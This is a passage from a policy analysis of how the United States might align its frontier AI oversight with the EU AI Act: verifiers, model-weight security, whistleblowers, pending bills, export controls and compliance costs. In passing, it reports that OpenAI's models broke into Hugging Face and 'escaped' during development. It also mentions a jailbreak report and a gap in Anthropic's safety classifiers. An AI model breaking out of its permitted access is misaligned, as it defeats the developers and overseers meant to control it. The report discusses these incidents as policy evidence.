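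*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a company with something to hide might have used the veto.

A developer can also be honestly mistaken about whether its safeguards are working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests or answers. An annual audit on a fixed date would have had an 11-in-12 chance of falling within that gap. The auditor would have found it only by testing the filters, since the written policy presumably listed them as on.

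This evidence concerns one company that volunteered for scrutiny, so it reveals little about how accurate other developers' reports are. Some may report much less. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

Voluntary reports do have value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi began as a sceptic but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Companies would probably write shorter reports if regulators punished every admission.

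### A federal supervisor or private verifiers

Congress could create a supervisor with powers like the AI Office's, either in CAISI or under the new Under Secretary. Its officials could demand records, test models and order changes. They would not depend on developers for business, could use classified intelligence, and could compare companies. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors, which would have to start from nothing.

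The amount of work is manageable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If a checker needed the same effort for each of five risks, twice a year, at five developers, the work would take about 1,400 person-weeks, or some 30 people working all year. At $500,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year. A developer enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier only after spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the developers could easily pay for the checks even if the work took five times as many people.

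Finding 30 qualified people who don't already work for a developer would be much harder. The government can rarely match developers' salaries, and officials who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. Private verifiers could pay more and hire faster, but they would depend on a handful of clients. A verifier with five developers as clients could lose a fifth of its income if one of them dropped it.

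The House bill relies on verifiers and has fairly strong provisions on their independence. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke a verifier's licence, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. The June draft would have put CAISI in charge of licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version gives the job to an Under Secretary whose office does not exist yet, sets aside no money for it, and allows 180 days to write the rules. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only after the first licence is granted, so any delay in licensing would delay verification by the same amount.

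The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms could afford the insurance without some protection, but with protection this broad, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

Congress could make verifiers more independent by changing who chooses and pays them. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

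The same design would suit frontier AI. Developers would pay a fee into a fund, and the Under Secretary would assign each developer a licensed verifier and replace that verifier every few years. Random assignment works less well with three verifiers than with dozens, because only one of the three may understand biological risks. A small team at CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests to check whether verifiers had missed anything, which would also give the government some expertise of its own.

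With private verifiers alone, American officials would still have weaker powers than their European counterparts. Congress could let them demand records and model access from any frontier developer when there is reason to suspect a violation. A hostile administration might use this power to harass a company, so officials should have to give reasons for each demand, and the company should be able to challenge it in court.

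### One outside evaluation for both governments

A verifier licensed in the United States could also serve as the independent evaluator that the Code requires. The timing would fit, because the verifier would report at least every six months and signatories already update the reports on their most capable models that often. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to tell the AI Office that it could find no qualified evaluator.

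An American verifier's job would overlap only partly with that of the Code's evaluator. The verifier would assess how a company manages catastrophic risk, while the evaluator tests a particular model for each systemic risk. One team could test a model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and give the same results to both governments. It would also need to assess manipulation for Europe and company-wide governance for the United States.

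The AI Office would probably want to see how the Under Secretary granted licences before relying on them. Officials from both sides could observe the same assessment, much as FDA staff watched European audits before accepting Europe's factory inspections. The verifier's contract would have to let it send the full results to both governments. If American law required part of a weapons test to stay secret, the verifier should tell the AI Office that it had withheld something.

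Even then, the AI Office could not always use the same people for its own investigations. Experts it appoints under Article 92 must be independent of AI providers, and a verifier paid by the developer might not qualify. Paying verifiers from a common fund would strengthen the case that they are independent. If both governments rely on one verifier, they could also both repeat its mistakes, so the AI Office should keep the option of retesting a model.

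### Security of model weights

Smith and colleagues also proposed matching the EU's cybersecurity requirements for model weights. This may be the easiest part of the European rules for the United States to copy, because the same protection serves both markets.

Under the Code, signatories decide which attackers they intend to stop, but these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They keep a register of every device that stores a model's weights, control access to the weights, and have independent experts review their security. They don't have to protect a model this way if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little.

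American texts are less specific. CSIS found security measures in every framework it compared except Anthropic's proposal to legislators, and it found that omission surprising. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would have large developers explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and could therefore adopt the Code's measures by regulation. These requirements would not apply to the hypothetical laboratory without revenue, because the bill does not require it to have a framework, even though its weights would be just as valuable to thieves.

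Security is also easier to check than most safeguards. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing traffic from its secure servers to 100 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 20 days. An auditor could try to send out a two-terabyte file of random numbers and see whether the limit held and how soon someone noticed. If the security team noticed within a day, a thief copying the weights would have got about 5% of them.

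Strict limits slow down researchers who need to move large files, and the burden would be greater for smaller developers. The Code's minimum may also be too low for the United States, because it doesn't require every signatory to plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services. The U.S. government could require such planning for the most capable models and offer classified help in return. It should leave the security plans at the developers' offices where possible, because a central collection of every laboratory's weaknesses would also be worth stealing.

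### Protecting employees who report problems

A company's engineers may know things it doesn't show auditors, such as which tests it never ran. CSIS describes whistleblower protection as inexpensive and highly effective, and found some form of it in most of the rules and proposals it compared. New York removed this protection from the RAISE Act. California kept it in SB 53, but the law's specific protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had misled a customer about those risks would have to rely on more general labour law.

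The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and in November 2025 the Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting them to the AI Office. But many of the people who know most about these models work in California, and the directive may do little to protect an engineer whose employer and job are both there.

The FRONTIER Act's July text contains no whistleblower protection, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections among the requirements in the June draft that preceded it. Congress could restore them or pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. According to congress.wiki's summary of that bill, a dismissed employee could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement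 and double back pay, and employers could not require staff to waive these rights.

AIWI compared the bill with best practice and notes that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors but nobody beyond them. The bill protects people who hold a "reasonable belief", so an employee would not need to prove a problem before reporting it. It also covers substantial dangers to public safety, but AIWI considers the attached wording about an "appropriate response" limiting. An employee might therefore have to argue about both the danger and how well the company responded to it.

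Developers may worry that employees will reveal trade secrets under the pretext of a safety complaint. Congress could address much of that concern by giving the strongest protection to reports made inside the company or to officials bound by secrecy, including those who license the verifiers. An engineer who told the Under Secretary about skipped tests would then keep her job, but under the July text the Under Secretary would still need the power to request the company's records.

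## Who in the United States could adopt these options

Most of the stronger forms of alignment, such as a general power like the AI Office's to demand developers' records, would require an act of Congress, while the weaker ones need only an agency's decision.

| Form of alignment | President and agencies | Congress | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Yes, through CAISI | Can fund the work or require developers to use the methods | Can refer to the methods in their own laws |
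| Duplicate filing | In part, through contracts or the Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes, unless federal law preempts it |
| Matching duties | Only as conditions of a contract | Yes | Yes, unless federal law preempts them |
| Recognition of EU filings | Only for requirements the executive set itself | Yes | Yes, for their own requirements |

### What agencies can do under existing law

CAISI can already work with the AI Office on tests, and the administration could sign the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 of the AI Act requires before the Commission shares documents. Testing models in the United States before release also requires no new law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses letting developers give CAISI their new models a few weeks before release. It prefers this to a mandatory checkpoint, which it expects later administrations to use for political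 ends.

CAISI may not have the staff to take on much more work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agency as sidelined and under-resourced and cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Federal agencies can also set conditions when they buy AI. Contracts could require developers that sell models to the government to send CAISI their EU model reports, which would amount to duplicate filing without a statute. There is precedent for this use of contracts: a July 2025 executive order required agencies to include terms on political neutrality in their contracts for language models.

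But the government is a fairly small customer. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded four leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic spent nearly 50 times that amount on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so a developer that disliked a condition could afford to turn down the contract. Courts may also reject conditions that have little to do with the purchase. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking President Biden's vaccine requirement for some contractors' staff, because the court doubted that procurement law allowed the requirement. Requiring a report on the model an agency is buying would be much easier to defend.

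The Defense Production Act applies even to developers that don't sell to the government. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it, and a president could use it again, with subpoenas if necessary, to demand copies of what developers send the AI Office about weapons and cyberattacks. The statute would be a poor basis for demanding their findings on discrimination. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing is a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a large developer, but its executives would presumably care about the prison term. The president could use this power only to collect information, and it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

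The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven companies how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could ask frontier developers for their EU model reports in the same way, but each request would be a separate inquiry rather than a regular filing requirement.

The FTC can also act against deceptive business practices. If a developer told American customers that it followed the Code of Practice and then skipped the tests the Code requires, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC could therefore enforce a European commitment, but only against companies that had advertised it. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

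### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

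Participation is voluntary, at least on paper. Just Security notes that the order creates no mandatory licensing. It argues that to require licenses, the president would have needed to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used an existing statute to restrict two models. Its export-control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law can apply to them because giving a foreign national controlled technology may count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic said it would have to disable both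 models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of them were foreign nationals.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration.

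Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Anthropic decision "entirely arbitrary". It said that Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) apparently triggered the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. It added that outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the models or disliked the company. Officials may have had good evidence that they could not publish, but a developer preparing a release in May 2026 could not have known what would get its model withdrawn in June.

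Export controls are also a poor tool for aligning with EU rules, because they can stop a company from supplying a model but don't make it test the model or report incidents. They are even weaker against models that anyone can download, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The voluntary framework has a similar gap, since it leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

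A directive like June's could also put a developer in breach of European law. If the AI Office demanded access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, the officials and experts using that access would nearly all be foreign nationals, so the developer could not obey both governments. The voluntary framework, which is still secret, might cause the same conflict before a release. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a joint American and European test of an unreleased model would require an exemption.

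The FRONTIER Act would limit such improvisation. According to the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), even the president would have to use the bill's emergency orders to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

The bill's protections might still come too late for a case like Anthropic's. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, which is longer than the 18 days June's controls lasted. In the meantime, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The bill would help more before an order is issued, because the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first.

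### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft also dealt with jobs, fraud and cybersecurity, and three of its provisions would have helped alignment directly. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises them, it would have:

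- established CAISI in law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale;
- told NIST to test a template for documenting AI models;
- directed federal officials to form coalitions on AI standards with like-minded governments.

The coalitions were partly meant to promote American standards abroad, so they would not necessarily have brought U.S. standards closer to the EU's. But they would have given officials a mandate to negotiate common standards.

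The sponsors turned the draft's rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with two more members from each party. The bill contains none of the three provisions and does not mention CAISI. However, the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law during seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases. This helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft.

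The bill then stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A day earlier, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

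In principle, that would bring the United States closer to the EU than the FRONTIER Act does, because the AI Office can also restrict a model without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. But by mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. If she prevailed, CAISI would be the obvious candidate and could bring the methods it develops with other countries into American law.

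Two more House proposals appeared on 19 November. Trahan revised the FRONTIER provisions, so the July text may no longer be the version its sponsors would try to pass. Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and a targeted emergency power, which are largely the same measures as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference from Obernolte and Trahan's approach is that states could go further than the federal rules. The SAFE AI sponsors are still writing the bill.

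### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The remaining four weeks or so are too little time for a proposal that has no text yet. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, but the committees will start again under Democratic majorities.

Democrats will then chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, where he cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess. Democrats will also be able to subpoena documents, including the secret testing framework. The president cannot veto a subpoena, although he can resist it in court.

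New laws are harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans can still block them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A veto could stop any statute that created matching duties, duplicate filing or federal recognition of EU filings. Congress could attach a smaller measure, such as money for CAISI's work with the AI Office, to a defence or spending bill that the president needs.

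The president needs Congress to pass a law preempting state AI laws, so a veto would not help him get rid of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. If the next Congress deadlocks, the laws of California, New York and Illinois will remain the main American counterpart to the EU's rules. The most likely federal bargain would probably give Democrats stronger duties for developers and give the president some preemption.

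### One American rule or several

A federal law can preempt state law as a ceiling, which bars states from regulating the subject at all, even with stricter rules, or as a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. The June draft would have set a three-year ceiling on state laws specifically about developing AI models. It would have displaced the three frontier laws and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), California's AB 2013 on training data.

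The July bill would restrict states more narrowly, but with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but California could argue that its law imposes nothing new because it has been in force since January 2026.

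From January, a developer that sells its models in the EU and all three states will face four sets of frontier rules. If the bill's ceiling worked as intended, the developer would face two. The AI Office would then have one American counterpart, which would make it much easier to agree on a common incident form or a shared report template. Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, makes the general case for uniform standards, contrasting them with "a fifty-state patchwork", in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

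Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposing view when he criticised the June draft, arguing that Congress would be turning today's floor into a ceiling and stopping states from responding to new harms. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* considers the July bill better but still objects to its preemption.

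A ceiling could even widen the gap with Europe. For example, a developer might have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over the past 36 months. California requires this company to publish a safety framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion. If the ceiling displaced California's law, only the EU would require the company to manage its risks under a framework.

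If the federal law set only a floor, California's requirement would survive. The developer would have to follow the federal law and any stricter state rules, so in principle it could face five sets of rules, counting the EU's, though most would overlap. The FRONTIER Act has stricter rules on stolen weights and loss of control than the state laws do, and its 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15 days. The developer's lawyers would still have to check each state's law for the remaining differences, and each new state law would add to that work.

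A floor also makes it easier to keep up with the EU. If the Commission added a new risk to its rules, a state could follow within a year or two. Under a ceiling, the change would have to come from Congress or, where the statute allowed it, from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### Whether states could move closer to Europe alone

California's legislature could act on its own to lower the state's compute threshold to 10^25 operations, require reports on manipulation, or amend SB 53 so that an EU incident report also meets the state's reporting requirement. Many of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so such a law would cover most U.S. frontier developers.

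The July bill would block only some of these options. Read literally, most of its ceiling on state law applies to catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition of that term leaves out manipulation and fundamental rights. A state could probably still require developers to assess those risks, write a copyright policy or give American customers the documentation that European ones receive. AB 2013 would probably remain in force too. The bill would restrict states more on incidents, because that part of the ceiling covers any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state probably could not require developers to report individual deaths, as the EU does.

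Even without preemption, the federal government can make it harder for states to regulate AI. CSIS notes that the government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

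States also cannot make a binding agreement with the EU unless Congress consents, but they can cooperate more loosely. In 2020 a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to an agreement linking California's carbon market with Quebec's. California and the AI Office could probably agree on a common form, as long as each remained free to abandon it.

### What an agreement with the EU could bind

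A formal agreement would bind the EU and the United States unequally. In the EU, the Council concludes international agreements, usually with Parliament's consent, and these agreements take precedence over ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. An agreement could therefore require the AI Office to accept test results from a laboratory that CAISI had approved, even though the Act has no such provision for GPAI models.

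The president could sign the same agreement alone, but this would not normally create duties for American companies, which need a basis in statute. If the agreement called for developers to report stolen weights to CAISI within five days, Congress would still have to pass the reporting duty. Congress could approve the whole agreement by ordinary legislation, or the Senate could consent to it as a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

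The EU–U.S. Data Privacy Framework is an example of what the two executive branches can do without any of these votes. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that protect it poorly. Under the framework, American companies can receive the data if they publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles, and the FTC can act against those that break the promise. President Biden limited American surveillance by executive order in 2022, and the European Commission accepted the arrangement in 2023.

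Something similar could work for frontier AI. Developers would publicly promise to follow the Code's safety chapter, CAISI would check their tests, the FTC would act on broken promises, and the AI Office would give weight to CAISI's findings. But the Commission cannot declare another country's oversight of GPAI models adequate under the AI Act, as it can for privacy under data-protection law, so the AI Office could treat the findings only as evidence. Executive arrangements are also fragile. The Court of Justice struck down both predecessors of the privacy framework, in 2015 and 2020, because they did not protect Europeans well enough from American surveillance.

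Trade disputes make any formal agreement less likely for now. In August 2025 the United States and the EU committed in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but they disagreed about what counted as one. That December the U.S. Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what the Representative considered discrimination against American ones. The companies named included Mistral AI, which has signed the Code.

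The trade dispute between the United States and the EU has mainly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms. A large fine on an American developer under the AI Act could easily extend it to the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The U.S. Trade Representative could investigate the fine as an unfair practice and propose tariffs in response. It would then be hard for the Commission to offer American developers easier terms without appearing to give in, and for an American president to defend adopting the rules behind the fine.

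Technical cooperation is less vulnerable to trade disputes because neither government has to change its laws or accept that the other's are reasonable. CAISI and the AI Office could finish a common testing protocol while trade officials argued about fines. But they could not jointly test a new American model if the Commerce Department had again barred foreigners from accessing it.

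## Should the United States align at all?

Supporters and opponents of alignment both often note that the large American developers already follow the EU's rules in order to sell there. Supporters conclude that a similar American rule would cost little, while opponents conclude that it would add little. Both can be right about a company that already does everything the rule requires. The remaining disagreement is about developers that don't yet meet those requirements, and about what the U.S. government could learn or enforce for itself.

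### What the administration and the companies want

The Trump administration openly opposes the EU's approach. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for an international regime "that fosters AI technology rather than strangles it", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, treats "red tape and onerous regulation" as an obstacle in the race with China. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt state laws.

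Yet the administration wants some of the same information as the AI Office. The Action Plan calls for the government to lead evaluations of the national security risks of frontier models. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process to ensure such models were "proven safe" before release. The order that followed in June relied on voluntary participation.

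On 29 September, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a White House AI pledge. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pledge, which has no legal force, with the EU's fines. The administration mainly objects to binding duties, but it has imposed some itself, such as export controls on Anthropic's models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation called the president's ad hoc measures worse than anything Biden had proposed. A predictable American law would address that complaint whether or not it resembled the EU's.

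The companies disagree about the Code. When Meta refused to sign it, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Gross, 2025, *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard*). Google signed, but warned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it said that flexible safety standards could preserve innovation.

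OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A year later, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to tighten SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

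### Whether American developers already comply

The evidence that developers already work much as the Code expects comes mostly from what companies have promised. Nearly all the large American developers have signed at least the Code's safety chapter. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published safety frameworks with the measures in that chapter. CSIS reports that they found a great deal of alignment, and takes this as a sign that developers' existing practices are already close to the Code.

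*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is much less encouraging. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both have signed the whole Code, so signing is little indication of how good a company's framework is.

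These findings are compatible because the researchers used different standards. A framework could promise to test each new model for biological risks and to add safeguards if the results are worrying. It would then cover the same subjects as the Code, but if it never defined "worrying" or specified who decides, it would score badly by the standards of a nuclear plant. The low scores may also partly reflect how new AI risk management is, a possibility noted in the study.

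Both comparisons rely on published documents, so neither shows what companies do in practice. The AI Office could find out, but it has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. American developers have accepted the EU's duties and have already written many of the documents. It is too early to say that they comply, and a U.S. rule that relied on their compliance would rest on an untested assumption.

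### What compliance costs

No one appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the GPAI rules. The most relevant estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which forecast the cost per model of complying with an early, stricter draft of the rules.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
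| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the largest model, the estimate includes about €644,000 for five staff to run extra internal evaluations for just over five months, €410,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its figures are rough. But even if the true cost for a 10^26 model were 20 times higher, it would be about 1.4% of the investment.

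The estimate leaves out delay, which may be the largest cost, and the cost of securing a model's weights. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $190 million in revenue, more than a hundred times the forecast cost of compliance. OpenAI said that its own stronger safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This shows that serious safety work can cost far more than the paperwork, but it doesn't measure the cost of the EU rules, because OpenAI adopted those safeguards after its models had escaped.

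Critics of the Act often cite much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two estimates, one that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates concern finished products, such as hiring tools, and neither can be applied to a frontier model. An expense of €400,000 could make a small software firm's product unviable, but it would be a negligible part of a training run that cost €1 billion.

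The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, worries more about fines. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) points out that the EU calculates them on worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. Nagrath uses the Act's highest ceiling, 7% of turnover, which would be nearly $20 billion, but that ceiling is for banned practices. The ceiling for breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is still roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's AI revenue. But Microsoft faces this risk whatever Congress does, and an American law that required the same work would not increase it.

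Washington's choice depends on how much an American rule would cost developers on top of the European one. A developer that sells in both markets would mostly pay for legal review, a second filing and any test the EU doesn't require, while one that sells only in the United States would pay the full cost of compliance. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like those OpenAI proposed could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. The table partly supports this worry, because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller budget. That is a good reason to exempt small developers from the expensive duties, as California does, but it only weakly supports exempting companies that can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

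### Whether Europe exports its rules

Many people who expect American firms to follow EU rules at home cite the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the EU's power to set standards beyond its borders through the size of its market. Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people use the phrase loosely for several different things. A company may follow an EU rule because it applies to the company directly, or choose to follow it everywhere because one worldwide product is cheaper than two. A foreign government may also copy the rule into its own law.

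Siegmann and Anderljung concluded in 2022 that companies would probably extend EU-compliant products worldwide and that other governments would probably pass similar laws, according to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026). The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, however, expects the EU to have limited influence on AI rules elsewhere.

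The broadest data come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation review of what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States (The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*). Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. If that figure rests on where the companies are based, it is wrong, because the Act also applies to companies based elsewhere that sell in the EU. Citing the Act in a disclosure also doesn't show that a company follows it in the United States, and very few of the 3,000 companies can be frontier developers.

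Companies can split their markets instead. Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed the "unpredictable" behaviour of regulators, as *The Geopolitics of AI Regulation* recounts. Other technology firms have made European versions of their products to avoid applying EU rules everywhere.

For frontier models, the effect probably depends on the duty. A developer that tests a model for Europe has tested the same model that Americans use, and it can't easily secure the weights in only one market. But it can easily limit its model reports, customer documentation and copyright policy to Europe. An American law would therefore have the least effect on testing and security, and the most on who receives the information. No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of what frontier developers do in the two markets.

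The states' laws resemble the EU's rules, although the EU could not require them to. Supporters of the Brussels effect think the EU simply exported its rules. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, described California's new transparency laws as a return of the effect, though their examples include a law on companion chatbots. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they hoped it would be a starting point for global standards.

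CSIS has a different explanation, which it calls coevolution. President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first internationally influential text on frontier models, and EU negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark when writing their own chapter. Afterwards, many of the same people worked on both American and European rules. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned. Many of the same civil society groups, and largely the same few companies, lobbied on both sets of rules.

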